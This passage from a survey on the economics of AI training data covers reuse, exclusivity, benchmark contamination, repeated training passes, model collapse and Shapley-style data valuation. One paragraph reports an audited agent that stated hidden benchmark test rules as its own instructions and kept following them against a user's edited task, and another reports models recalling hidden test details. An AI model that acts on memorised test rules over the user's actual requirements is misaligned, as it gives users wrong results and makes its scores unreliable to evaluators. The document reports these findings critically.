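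*Economies of scope in data aggregation* (Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, measured the effect. The team predicted health outcomes from a dataset of health records and health-related information, adding predictors step by step. A 1% increase in the number of predictors improved accuracy by 0.087% to 0.132%. If that rate held, doubling the number of predictors would improve accuracy by 6% to 10%.

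The study is useful because there was little earlier evidence on this question, but it doesn't show that a pool is always worth more than the sum of its parts. If accuracy grows as the number of predictors to the power 0.1, half the predictors give 93% of the full accuracy. Whether the last 7% justifies combining the data depends on the value of a correct prediction, which may be much higher in a hospital than in an advertising campaign.

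To benefit from reuse, a firm needs only a copy of the data and permission to use it. The other kind of economy of scope, combining variables, is harder to achieve and raises more privacy concerns because someone has to match records about the same people across different sources.

### Paying once for a foundation model

Training data can be reused when several developers train models on the same dataset, and again when many applications run on the same model. In *Consumers should own their data*, a column for a general audience, Jones and Tonetti use the example of medical scans. A thousand firms can train algorithms on the same scans, and a thousand hospitals can use one trained algorithm.

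A foundation model spreads the cost of data and training across many applications. Suppose the data costs 100, training costs 200, and each application is worth 15 and costs 5 to build on the model. Thirty applications cover the 300 spent on data and training, and forty leave a gain of 100. If every application had to train its own model, each would lose 190 even if the data were free. A foundation model therefore makes the data useful for applications far too small to pay for their own training run.

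A firm that builds an application may never see the original training data, and it benefits from that data only through the model's weights. If the licence allows, the model's developer can also reuse the data to train its next model, which needs new computing but not necessarily new text.

The gain of 100 in this example comes from the data, the computing and the engineers' work together. Some of the data may contribute nothing to a particular application. An archive of German newspapers probably does little for a coding assistant, even though the assistant runs on a model trained on it. The number of applications therefore shows how widely a dataset has spread, but is a weaker measure of how much the dataset contributes to each one.

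### Uses that nobody foresaw

Some of the uses in the formula don't exist yet when someone has to decide whether to keep the data. The possibility of such uses still adds value, because the owner can wait to learn what a use is worth before paying to adapt the data. Suppose a future use is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and adapting the data costs 40. An owner who has to pay for the adaptation now can expect to gain 10. An owner who can wait until the value is known will adapt the data only if the use is worth 100, and can expect to gain 30. The difference of 20 is the option value of waiting. It grows with uncertainty. If the use is instead worth 200 with a probability of one in four, and otherwise nothing, the average benefit is still 50, but the owner who waits can expect to gain 40.

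Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages into a public archive since 2007, is probably the clearest case in AI of reuse adding value to data. *From Data Creator to Data Reuser* (Borgman and Groth, 2024) reports that it spends roughly $200,000 a year on maintaining the archive. At that rate, it would have spent less than $4 million by 2024. Its pages later became a main source of text for training large language models, a use that hardly anyone could have planned for in 2007.

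Examples of successful reuse can lead people to overestimate option value, because the archives that nobody used are forgotten. Borgman and Groth point out that research projects often produce far more data than anyone can or should preserve, and that reuse may never happen. Data has no option value in Jones and Tonetti's model, because they assume for simplicity that data loses all its value at the end of each period.

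Adapting data to unforeseen uses also tends to take a lot of work. Borgman and Groth explain this by the distance between the people who create data and the people who reuse it. They may be separated by field, methods, collaboration, curation, purpose or time. The greater the distance, the more work reuse takes and the less likely it is to succeed. In one of their examples, a researcher publishes data on energy use in a region. Climate modellers would want software that loads the data into their models and exact descriptions of when the measurements were made. Teachers would want explanations for students, and policy makers would want the data in the formats they already use.

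A creator can do some of the adaptation work once for all users. If better documentation costs 10 and lowers each user's adaptation cost from 5 to 2, it pays off once there are four users. But the creator has to guess who the users will be.

Few good figures exist on these costs. Borgman and Groth report that the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large study of how the disease progresses, cost about $130 million a year a decade ago and spent 10% to 15% of that on sharing data. In a Dutch study of digital heritage archives, staff accounted for 72% of the costs. Published estimates mostly cover storage and archives, and leave out the hours creators and reusers put in. A is probably the least measured of the three terms in the reuse formula.

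### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank illustrates every term of the formula. Structural biologists set it up in 1971, with seven structures, so that laboratories could study each other's results. Almost fifty years later, Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold 2. The company said in 2020 that it had used about 170,000 structures from the archive, along with large databases of protein sequences whose structures were unknown. Training took a few weeks on computing power that DeepMind compared to 100 to 200 graphics processors. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later released more than 200 million predicted structures for free, and two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

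Replacing the archive's roughly 230,000 structures would cost $19 billion, or about $80,000 each. No AI company would have paid that for training data in the hope that the method would work. DeepMind didn't have to, because laboratories had already done the experiments for their own research. Counting the whole $19 billion as the cost of producing the archive would be misleading, because most of it paid for discoveries the laboratories wanted anyway. Reuse added only the cost of depositing, checking and storing the results.

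The estimated benefit of $2.5 billion a year in researchers' time is about 500 times the $5 million that the archive costs to run. At that rate, the benefit to users would cover the full $19 billion in less than eight years. Any gains from AlphaFold are additional, although they are partly due to the sequence databases, the computing and the program's design.

The Protein Data Bank was unusually easy to adapt for training AlphaFold because it records protein structures, which are what AlphaFold predicts, and they were already in a common format. Most datasets need much more adaptation before they can be reused.

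### How concentrated reuse is

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets, often ones that other people had built for a different task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they counted.

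Counts for language models show a similar pattern. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for Mozilla, Baack (2024) found that at least 30 of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used some version of Common Crawl. Some scientific datasets are also widely reused. Borgman and Groth cite about 140 million downloads and more than 3,500 publications for the Alzheimer's data. Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems at a cost of about $1.8 million a year, reports more than 5,000 papers citing its COVID-19 data. These counts are only a rough guide to benefit, since one researcher may download thousands of files for a single project, and a paper can cite a dataset in passing.

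When reuse is concentrated in a few datasets, the average number of uses is a poor guide to any single dataset. Suppose 100 datasets have the costs and benefits given at the start of this section. If 99 of them have one use each and one has 200, the average is almost exactly three uses per dataset. The collection gains 3,455, but 99 datasets lose 55 each. A funder who judged each dataset by its own record would have stopped paying for nearly all of them. To keep the one that produced the gain, the funder would have needed to know in advance which it was.

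## How reuse across applications reduces value

One user's gain often affects what the others gain, but the reuse formula adds up the benefits as if it did not. Take the same dataset as before, which costs 100 to produce and is worth 50 to a single user who spends 5 adapting it, and let every additional user lower everyone's benefit by 5. Five users then gain 25 each, or 125 in total, which leaves 25 after the production cost. A sixth user would still gain 20 and has no reason to count the others' losses, but would take 5 from each of them, so the total after the production cost would fall to 20.

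Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this "emergent rivalry", and list leaked benchmarks, ageing, deliberate poisoning and overuse among its causes. The term covers losses that only move money from one firm to another as well as losses that leave almost everybody worse off.

### Rivals with the same data

Prices for RL environments give some idea of what buyers will pay to keep data from competitors. In Barber and Denain's early 2026 interviews, two founders of environment companies independently said that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Most of the other prices in the interviews come from one or two people.

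| What the buyer gets | Reported price |
|---|---|
| A replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract for many tasks | $300,000 to $500,000 according to one researcher, often over $1 million a quarter according to one founder |

If the exclusive price is 4.5 times the shared price, a seller needs five shared buyers to earn more than an exclusive sale would bring. At a shared price of $20,000, the exclusive price is $90,000, while four shared buyers bring in $80,000 and five bring in $100,000. Support costs can raise the number of buyers needed. If each buyer costs the seller $4,000 to support, an exclusive sale leaves $86,000 and five shared sales leave $80,000, so the seller needs a sixth buyer.

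A seller who expects four or five customers has to charge four or five times as much for an exclusive deal to make up for the lost sales, even if the buyer's rivals would have gained nothing from the data. The exclusivity premium therefore doesn't measure the value of beating a competitor. The interviews do offer some separate evidence that secrecy matters, because developers say they build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

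As in Jones and Tonetti's model, much of what a firm loses to a rival is the rival's gain. Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for customers who need help with spreadsheets. If only A has a good training environment, A gains 90, including 60 from customers who leave B, and customers gain 10 from the better product. The total gain is 90 − 60 + 10 = 40. If B gets the environment too, neither firm takes customers from the other, and customers get most of the benefit because the firms compete. A and B then gain 10 each and customers gain 70. A gains 80 less than when only it had the environment, but the total gain rises from 40 to 90.

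The private loss becomes a social one if it stops anyone from producing the data. If the environment costs 30 to build, A will build it if A can keep it exclusive. But if A expects B to get a free copy at once, A would lose 20 by building it. A then won't build it, and everyone together misses out on a gain of 60. This is the usual argument for letting owners exclude others from their data.

Exclusion also has a social cost. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, argues that without non-discriminatory access to content such as news archives and online forums, only the largest AI firms will be able to train on it, and both the AI and content markets will consolidate. The worked example omits this effect because it assumes that B survives long enough to compete.

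### Tests that stop measuring

Developers keep back a holdout, a set of examples that the model doesn't train on, because testing a model on questions it has already seen reveals little about it.

Reusing a holdout test set can make its scores unreliable even if nobody trains on it. If 101 models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the luckiest will score about 54%. A developer who sees all the scores can do better by reversing every answer of any model that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of the 101 models. The vote will be right on about 60% of the test questions but only 50% of new ones, because the scores gave the developer information only about the answers to that test.

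Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) analysed this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They call it adaptive because each choice depends on earlier results. It also arises when competitors tune their models against the same public test for years. Their solution, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the developer's access to the holdout. When the developer submits a model, Thresholdout compares the model's average result on the training data with its average result on the holdout. If the two are close, the developer learns only that, which is one bit of information. If they differ, the developer gets the holdout average with random noise added.

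Dwork and colleagues proved that a holdout accessed through Thresholdout can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. In effect, a holdout can reveal only a limited amount of information before it becomes unreliable, and all its users share that limit. Thresholdout lets them make many more queries before they reach it.

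Test questions on the public web can leak into a model's training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such leaks for GSM8k, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. The researchers, who worked at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from a language model, and called the new set GSM1k. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Another group solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

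Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8k questions tended to have a larger gap, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that did 6% worse, solved more than half of the new problems, so a contaminated score can exaggerate a real ability. To preserve GSM1k's value as a test, Zhang and colleagues prevented its reuse by keeping it private. They promised to release it once three open models of different origin reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first.

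Contamination is particularly hard to avoid when a test comes from data that developers already train on. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software, and a model passes if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see. The original repairs are public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each bug. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task for some bugs. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one task referred to a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention, and it correctly recalled which later release had introduced the parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores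 on the benchmark. The evidence shows that the leak was widespread, but not how many points it added to any model's score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured benchmark leakage in four Chinese base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after the answer. They counted a question as leaked only if the model then wrote out another complete question from the same test, with its answer, that it hadn't been shown. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions and, in one case, a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

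| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could probably solve some of the questions it recited. Its HumanEval score drops from 100 to under 4, which is implausibly low for a model that is so good at other things. Its true average is probably between the two columns, so a customer can't tell from these tests whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four.

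Leaks can also change how a model behaves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Kimi K3.1, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 23% of attempts, the agent stated rules from a benchmark's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the agent still followed the original rule. A user with a similar job but different requirements would get the wrong result.

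The developer of a contaminated model may benefit, at least until someone checks for contamination. The losses fall on customers who choose a worse model, on competitors who kept the test out of their training data, and on the people who wrote the test. Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, believes that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). OpenAI's answer is to have experts write tests in private, which it describes as resource-intensive, and every leaked benchmark adds to the expense.

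### Text and tasks that wear out

A developer who runs short of text can train on it more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what the extra passes are worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass through 178 billion tokens. (The loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text.)

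They summarised their results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With 100 billion distinct tokens, four passes process 400 billion tokens and are worth about 372 billion fresh ones. Sixteen passes process 1.6 trillion tokens and are worth about 1.05 trillion fresh ones. No number of passes can be worth more than 1.6 trillion fresh tokens.

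The limit depends partly on the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the same framework to compare ordinary language models, which always predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens. The diffusion models did better when data was scarce.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, are less optimistic about many repeats. They trained models of each size on fresh text alone, and used those results to work out how much fresh text would have matched each repeated run. If two passes through 1 billion tokens are as good as 1.9 billion fresh tokens, for example, the 1 billion repeated tokens are worth 0.9 of fresh ones. They found that

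- the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh text, whatever the size of the training run
- the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300
- with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

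Too many passes can also do harm. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended up worse. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't represent this, because in it an extra pass never lowers D′. Repeating one portion of the text several times in a row was also much worse than spreading the repeats out. Chai and Xiong's models are very small by commercial standards, so their exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But if larger models do tolerate fewer passes, an archive of fixed size can be reused less as models grow.

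The Soofi team made 8.4 passes through its best German web text, which were worth about 6.8 passes of fresh text by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, or less if Chai and Xiong are right. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that the developer repeats the whole collection, whereas German was only part of the mix.

Repeated passes over the same text eventually add little to the model being trained, but they don't use up the text. A developer who trains another model from scratch gets the full value of the first pass again. The only loss is the computing power a developer uses on those extra passes.

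RL tasks similarly lose value as models learn to solve them. Barber and Denain report that several interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might discard the task for harder ones.

Marks on a task still contain information when a model passes it 70% of the time, because two attempts get different marks 42% of the time, compared with 50% at a pass rate of 50% and only 4% at a pass rate of 2%. A developer who drops a task at 70% is therefore probably saving computing power for harder tasks. The discarded task could still be useful to a competitor whose model passes it 10% of the time, which is a reason for sellers to avoid exclusive deals. For the original buyer, the task's working life may be very short, although Barber and Denain's figures don't show how short.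 A task that cost $2,000 is only worth that much to the buyer while the buyer's model is bad at it.

### Data outside its original setting

A competitor or a leak can reduce the value of data that still fits its purpose. Data can also lose value when someone reuses it for a purpose it doesn't fit. Borgman and Groth's point about the distance between data creators and reusers mostly concerned the cost of closing it. In the cases here, the reuser didn't or couldn't close that distance.

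SWE-bench Verified is another example. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original repair, so they rejected other repairs that worked. One test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't ask for. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the model was given the description of only one but tested on all three.

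None of this was a fault when the tests were written. Programmers wrote them to check one particular repair, in a project where everybody could see the surrounding discussion. The tests became unreliable when researchers reused them to grade repairs by somebody who had only a short description. OpenAI had already paid experts to check the benchmark in 2024, with three people reviewing each problem, and these faults got through. (The 138 problems were a selection of difficult ones, so the rate for all 500 is presumably lower.)

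Skills learned from RL tasks can also transfer poorly. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. A researcher at an AI lab complained about the many hastily made, buggy copies of websites on offer. A model that practises on one may learn to get around bugs that the real site doesn't have.

Data can lose its legal context too. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that nobody can tell from a dataset alone whether its creators consented to a use or whether its licence is valid. Two identical files can differ in legal status. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a US court decided that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought, but not on books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Another court ruled in favour of Meta in a case with very similar facts,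 but warned that better evidence could have changed the result. A buyer would need to know where each copy came from, and even then couldn't be sure that training on it was lawful.

Missing records hurt honest sellers as well as buyers. If half the datasets on offer have clear rights and are worth 100, and half have doubtful rights and are worth 20, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 60. Sellers with clear rights then get at least 40 less than their data is worth, and some will stop selling, which lowers the average quality and the price further. Economists call this a market for lemons. The problem probably gets worse each time a dataset changes hands, because the buyer is further from the people who know where it came from. There seem to be few measurements of how often this happens or what it costs.

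### Output that comes back as training data

When many firms train models on the same public text, people publish some of the models' output, and that output ends up in the text used to train the next generation of models. This makes the text less valuable to everyone who trains on it later, and each firm causes only a small part of the loss.

The worst outcome is usually called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed it in a small language model, OPT-125m, by training each version on the output of the previous one. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, they reported "irreversible defects". Rare events disappeared and the output became much narrower. The survey also covers a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

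*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that it can be eased if each generation adds synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. Shumailov's procedure is closer to replacement, whereas developers usually keep their old data, so collapse may be less of a risk in practice than these results suggest.

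Another reply is that collapse can be slow. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers use the term too loosely, discusses a simple model that is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Each generation draws a sample from the list and replaces the probabilities with the sample's frequencies. An outcome missing from one sample can never return, so eventually only one is left. The expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the list, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. With 50,000 equally likely outcomes and a million draws per generation, it would take on the order of ten million generations.

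Rare outcomes disappear much sooner. If an outcome has a probability of one in a million, a sample of a million draws will miss it 37% of the time, so it has a better than one in three chance of being lost in the first generation. For the value of data, this is probably the more important figure. Few buyers will ever face a model that produces only one sentence, but a hospital or a translator of a small language may depend on exactly the cases that go first. (Real language models generalise, so they can produce sentences that weren't in their sample, and the simple model may be too pessimistic about them.)

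Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that there is no general definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than the error from training on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could count as collapsed even if synthetic data had improved it slightly, whereas a valuer wants to know what the data adds compared with not having it.

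It is also unclear who could apply the remedies. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, points out that the usual remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels for it. A developer with an archive of text from before chatbots can trust that text, but often can't tell real from synthetic in newer web text and has no control over what other people publish.

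Using an economic model, Dai and colleagues reach the more pessimistic conclusion that problems can arise even if people keep supplying fresh work. In the model, creators estimate the right answer to a question. Each estimate contains an individual error, which the creator can reduce with effort, and a share of a common bias. Original creators have almost none of this bias, while imitators have a lot. An AI firm buys and combines the estimates, and earns more when the combined estimate is more precise.

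Even strong copyright doesn't lead to enough original work in this model. Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort h adds 1 to the firm's revenue, and effort costs the creator (c ÷ 2) × h². The ideal amount for society is h = 1 ÷ c. But a creator only supplies h if the firm pays c × h for each unit, so the firm's total cost is c × h², and it maximizes its profit at h = 1 ÷ (2c). The firm buys half the ideal amount because buying more would raise the price of every unit. The shortfall is smaller for imitators because their work is redundant, so the ideal amount is already low. In a large market with only imitators, they supply about 79% of the ideal amount. Dai and colleagues call the difference between the two shortfalls the "originality penalty".

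They then let the AI model improve over time, and assume that imitators rely on it more as it gets better, which strengthens the common bias. They call the result the "curse of precision". It limits both the price of data and the quality of the model.

The price is limited because the firm pays everyone the same rate. Once the firm has a lot of imitators' work, more of it is worth almost nothing. If nine out of ten creators are imitators, an average unit of new work is then worth only 0.1, however scarce original work has become, so the firm won't pay more than that. Original creators leave if they can earn more elsewhere.

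The limit on quality applies if they all leave. With an unlimited supply of imitators' work, the model's precision K settles where

K × (σ² + λK) × β² = 1

Here σ² is the variation in the common bias that is unrelated to AI, β is how much of the bias imitators share, and λ is how much a better model adds to it. If σ² and β are both 1, K can't exceed 1 when λ is 0, or 0.62 when λ is 1. So most of the limit in this example comes from imitation, and AI feedback lowers it by 38%.

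The assumption of a single price is important because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, original creators would have no reason to leave if the firm could pay them more than imitators. They make this assumption because originality is hard to verify at the time of purchase, especially when firms buy or scrape text in bulk. That seems reasonable for web text, but less so for commissioned expert data, where buyers choose whom they hire. They also assume that the firm considers only its immediate profit. As a remedy, they propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays each according to what their work adds, though they assume it has full information.

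Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, people contribute to a shared resource, such as a question-and-answer site, because they want it to be good. An AI trained on their contributions can produce similar ones. This gives people more reason to supply the contributions that take more effort, and the overall quality rises. However, a platform that pays for extra contributions gets less for its money.

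The two models predict different responses when a machine can produce the easy part of people's work. In Gans's model, contributors move on to harder things, while in Dai and colleagues' model, the original creators may leave because the price is too low. The answer could well differ between volunteers who care about a site and professionals who have to make a living. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which traffic on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. This is evidence that people contribute less, but Gans's prediction is about the quality of what they still contribute, which traffic figures don't measure.

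## Measuring what a dataset adds to one model

Dai and colleagues' intermediary would pay creators according to what their work adds, which assumes that someone can measure it. For one model and one test, researchers mostly use the leave-one-out value or the Shapley value, which can differ greatly for the same dataset.

Both need a utility function U, which gives a score to any combination of datasets. U(S) is usually the accuracy, on a separate validation set, of a model trained on the combination S. If N is the whole collection, the leave-one-out value of dataset i is the loss from taking out i and keeping everything else:

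Leave-one-out(i) = U(N) − U(N without i)

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, considers every combination that i could join:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [U(S with i) − U(S)]

Here n is the number of datasets, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every combination S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the datasets are added in random order. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins them.

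### Three datasets

Suppose datasets X and Y are duplicates and Z is different. A model trained on X or Y alone scores 10, and one trained on Z alone scores 4. A model trained on both X and Y still scores 10, because the second copy adds nothing. Adding Z to either copy, or to both, raises the score to 18.

The leave-one-out values are 0 for X, 0 for Y and 8 for Z. The Shapley values take into account all six possible orders of arrival.

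| Order | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| X, Z, Y | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Y, Z, X | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Z, X, Y | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Average | 5.67 | 5.67 | 6.67 |

The averages add up to 18, apart from rounding.

Leave-one-out is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to renew one licence. Dropping X doesn't lower the score as long as Y stays. But dropping both would lower it by 14, even though each has a leave-one-out value of zero. Leave-one-out is also a poor way to divide a payment, because its values add up to only 8 of the 18.

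The Shapley value divides the whole 18 and treats the two duplicates equally. It is a reasonable rule if the three owners have already agreed to pool their data and share the proceeds. It is much less useful to a buyer. X has a Shapley value of 5.67, but it adds 10 for a developer with no data, 14 for one who holds Z, and 0 for one who holds Y.

The shares also depend on who else takes part. With only X and Z in the pool, X gets 12 and Z gets 6. If somebody then copies X and enters the copy as Y, the model does not improve, but the copier gets 5.67, the owner of X loses 6.33, and the owner of Z gains 0.67.

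### What the axioms do and don't establish

People often defend the Shapley value on the grounds that it alone satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Null player: a dataset that never changes the score, whatever it joins, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two datasets that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate scores, the value is the sum of the separate values.
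- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the whole collection (less the score with no data, if that isn't zero).

Linearity lets a valuer calculate a value for each test question and add the values up, and in principle do the same for several tasks.

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) brought the Shapley value into machine learning as "Data Shapley". It lists only the first three conditions. Leave-one-out satisfies all three, although the paper objects that it doesn't. In the example, leave-one-out treats X and Y equally, gives zero to anything that never helps, and adds up across test questions. The Banzhaf value, which averages a dataset's contributions to all combinations with equal weight, also satisfies all three. It gives X, Y and Z 6, 6 and 7, which add up to 19, one more than the total to be shared.

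Efficiency, the condition that singles out the Shapley value, is essential for dividing a fixed sum of money, but there is no obvious reason to require it when the aim is to find bad records or decide what to buy. Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, partly because that value ignores privacy and people's personal connection to their data.

### Estimating the values

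Three datasets give eight combinations to score, including the empty one, and 30 give about a billion. Scoring each combination requires training a model. All practical methods avoid most of this training, but they make different trade-offs to do so.

**Sampling.** Ghorbani and Zou start from the training records, the learning algorithm and a validation set, and then

1. put the records in a random order
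2. add them one at a time, train a new model after each addition, and credit the record with the change in score
3. stop once the score is within a small tolerance of the score on the full data, and count the remaining records as adding nothing
4. repeat with new random orders and average the results.

Evaluating one order of 1,000 records can take up to 1,000 training runs. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 records, small enough to calculate the values exactly, the estimates had a correlation of 98.4% to 99.5% with the true values. For larger datasets, Ghorbani and Zou could only compare one approximation with another. Estimates from a faster version, which makes a single pass through the data for each order, had a correlation of 0.86 with those from the main method on breast cancer records but only 0.57 on photographs of flowers.

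The values can be used to find mislabeled records. In three tests with deliberately wrong labels, an inspector who started with the lowest-valued records found the errors sooner than one who used leave-one-out, which did about as well as random checking on two of the three models. In another test, the team used an image search to collect a cheap training set of skin photographs, removed the pictures with negative values and gave the highest-valued ones more weight. Accuracy on expert photographs rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

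A dataset's value also depends on the model trained on it. Ghorbani and Zou valued the records of 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers, using three types of model. The rankings of the centres under logistic regression and random forests had an average correlation of about 0.5, ranging from 0.18 to 0.80 across cancers. For one cancer, the correlation between the rankings under logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour model was slightly negative. A centre that ranks high for one developer may therefore rank low for another, even if both want to predict the same disease.

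**One training run.** Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method needs a validation set before training starts, and it collects the values while the model trains. Each record in a batch produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which the weights should move to predict that record better. If this is also a direction that improves predictions on the validation set, the record gets credit:

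value of z ≈ Σₜ ηₜ × (validation gradient · gradient of z)

The sum is over the training steps t in which the model sees z, and ηₜ is the size of step t. The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions.

The saving comes from treating the effects of the records in a batch as additive. Each record then adds the same amount whatever came before it, so there is no need to average its contribution over different orders. The drawback is that two copies in the same batch both get full credit. Wang and colleagues therefore also offer a second-order version with a term for the interaction between records, which lowers the credit of a record that resembles others in its batch.

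The simple version took about as long as ordinary training, and the second-order version about twice as long. Their estimates of the change in validation loss from a single step were off by less than 10% and less than 4%, respectively. These errors don't measure how well the method predicts the result of training without a given record, because the method always starts from the weights that the actual run produced. It therefore gives an early record no credit for changing the model in ways that let it learn more from later records.

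Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a model that trains in about four days on one graphics processor. About 16% of the texts in a supposedly clean collection had negative second-order values, and removing them let the model reach the same loss in about 25% fewer training steps. With a mathematical text as the validation set, general web pages had a positive value in the first few steps, then a negative one, and finally settled near zero, while scientific papers contributed the most value. So a text can help a model learn the basics of language early in training but add almost nothing to a specialised skill later in the same run.

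They also checked how a Wikipedia passage from the training data ranked among about 320,000 training texts for predicting texts that were less and less like it.

| Text to predict | Rank by second-order value | Rank by shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the passage | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 1.6 |
| Different text on a similar topic | 142 | 20,917 |

Ranks are averages over several texts. Wang and colleagues conclude that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The experiment supports the premise that a text can influence output that doesn't copy it. But a text can rank high among 320,000 and still contribute very little, and whether such influence deserves payment is a legal and moral question that a ranking can't settle.

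**Influence at the scale of a language model.** Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, start from a finished model. They estimate the effect of leaving out one record with an influence function, a technique from statistics:

influence = (gradient of the test text) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training record)

H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes. Multiplying the record's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would shift if the record were missing. For a model with billions of weights, both the matrix and the gradients are too large to handle, so Choe and colleagues compress each gradient with a method called LoGra and store the results on disk. To value the training data for a new output, the software computes that output's compressed gradient and compares it with all the stored ones.

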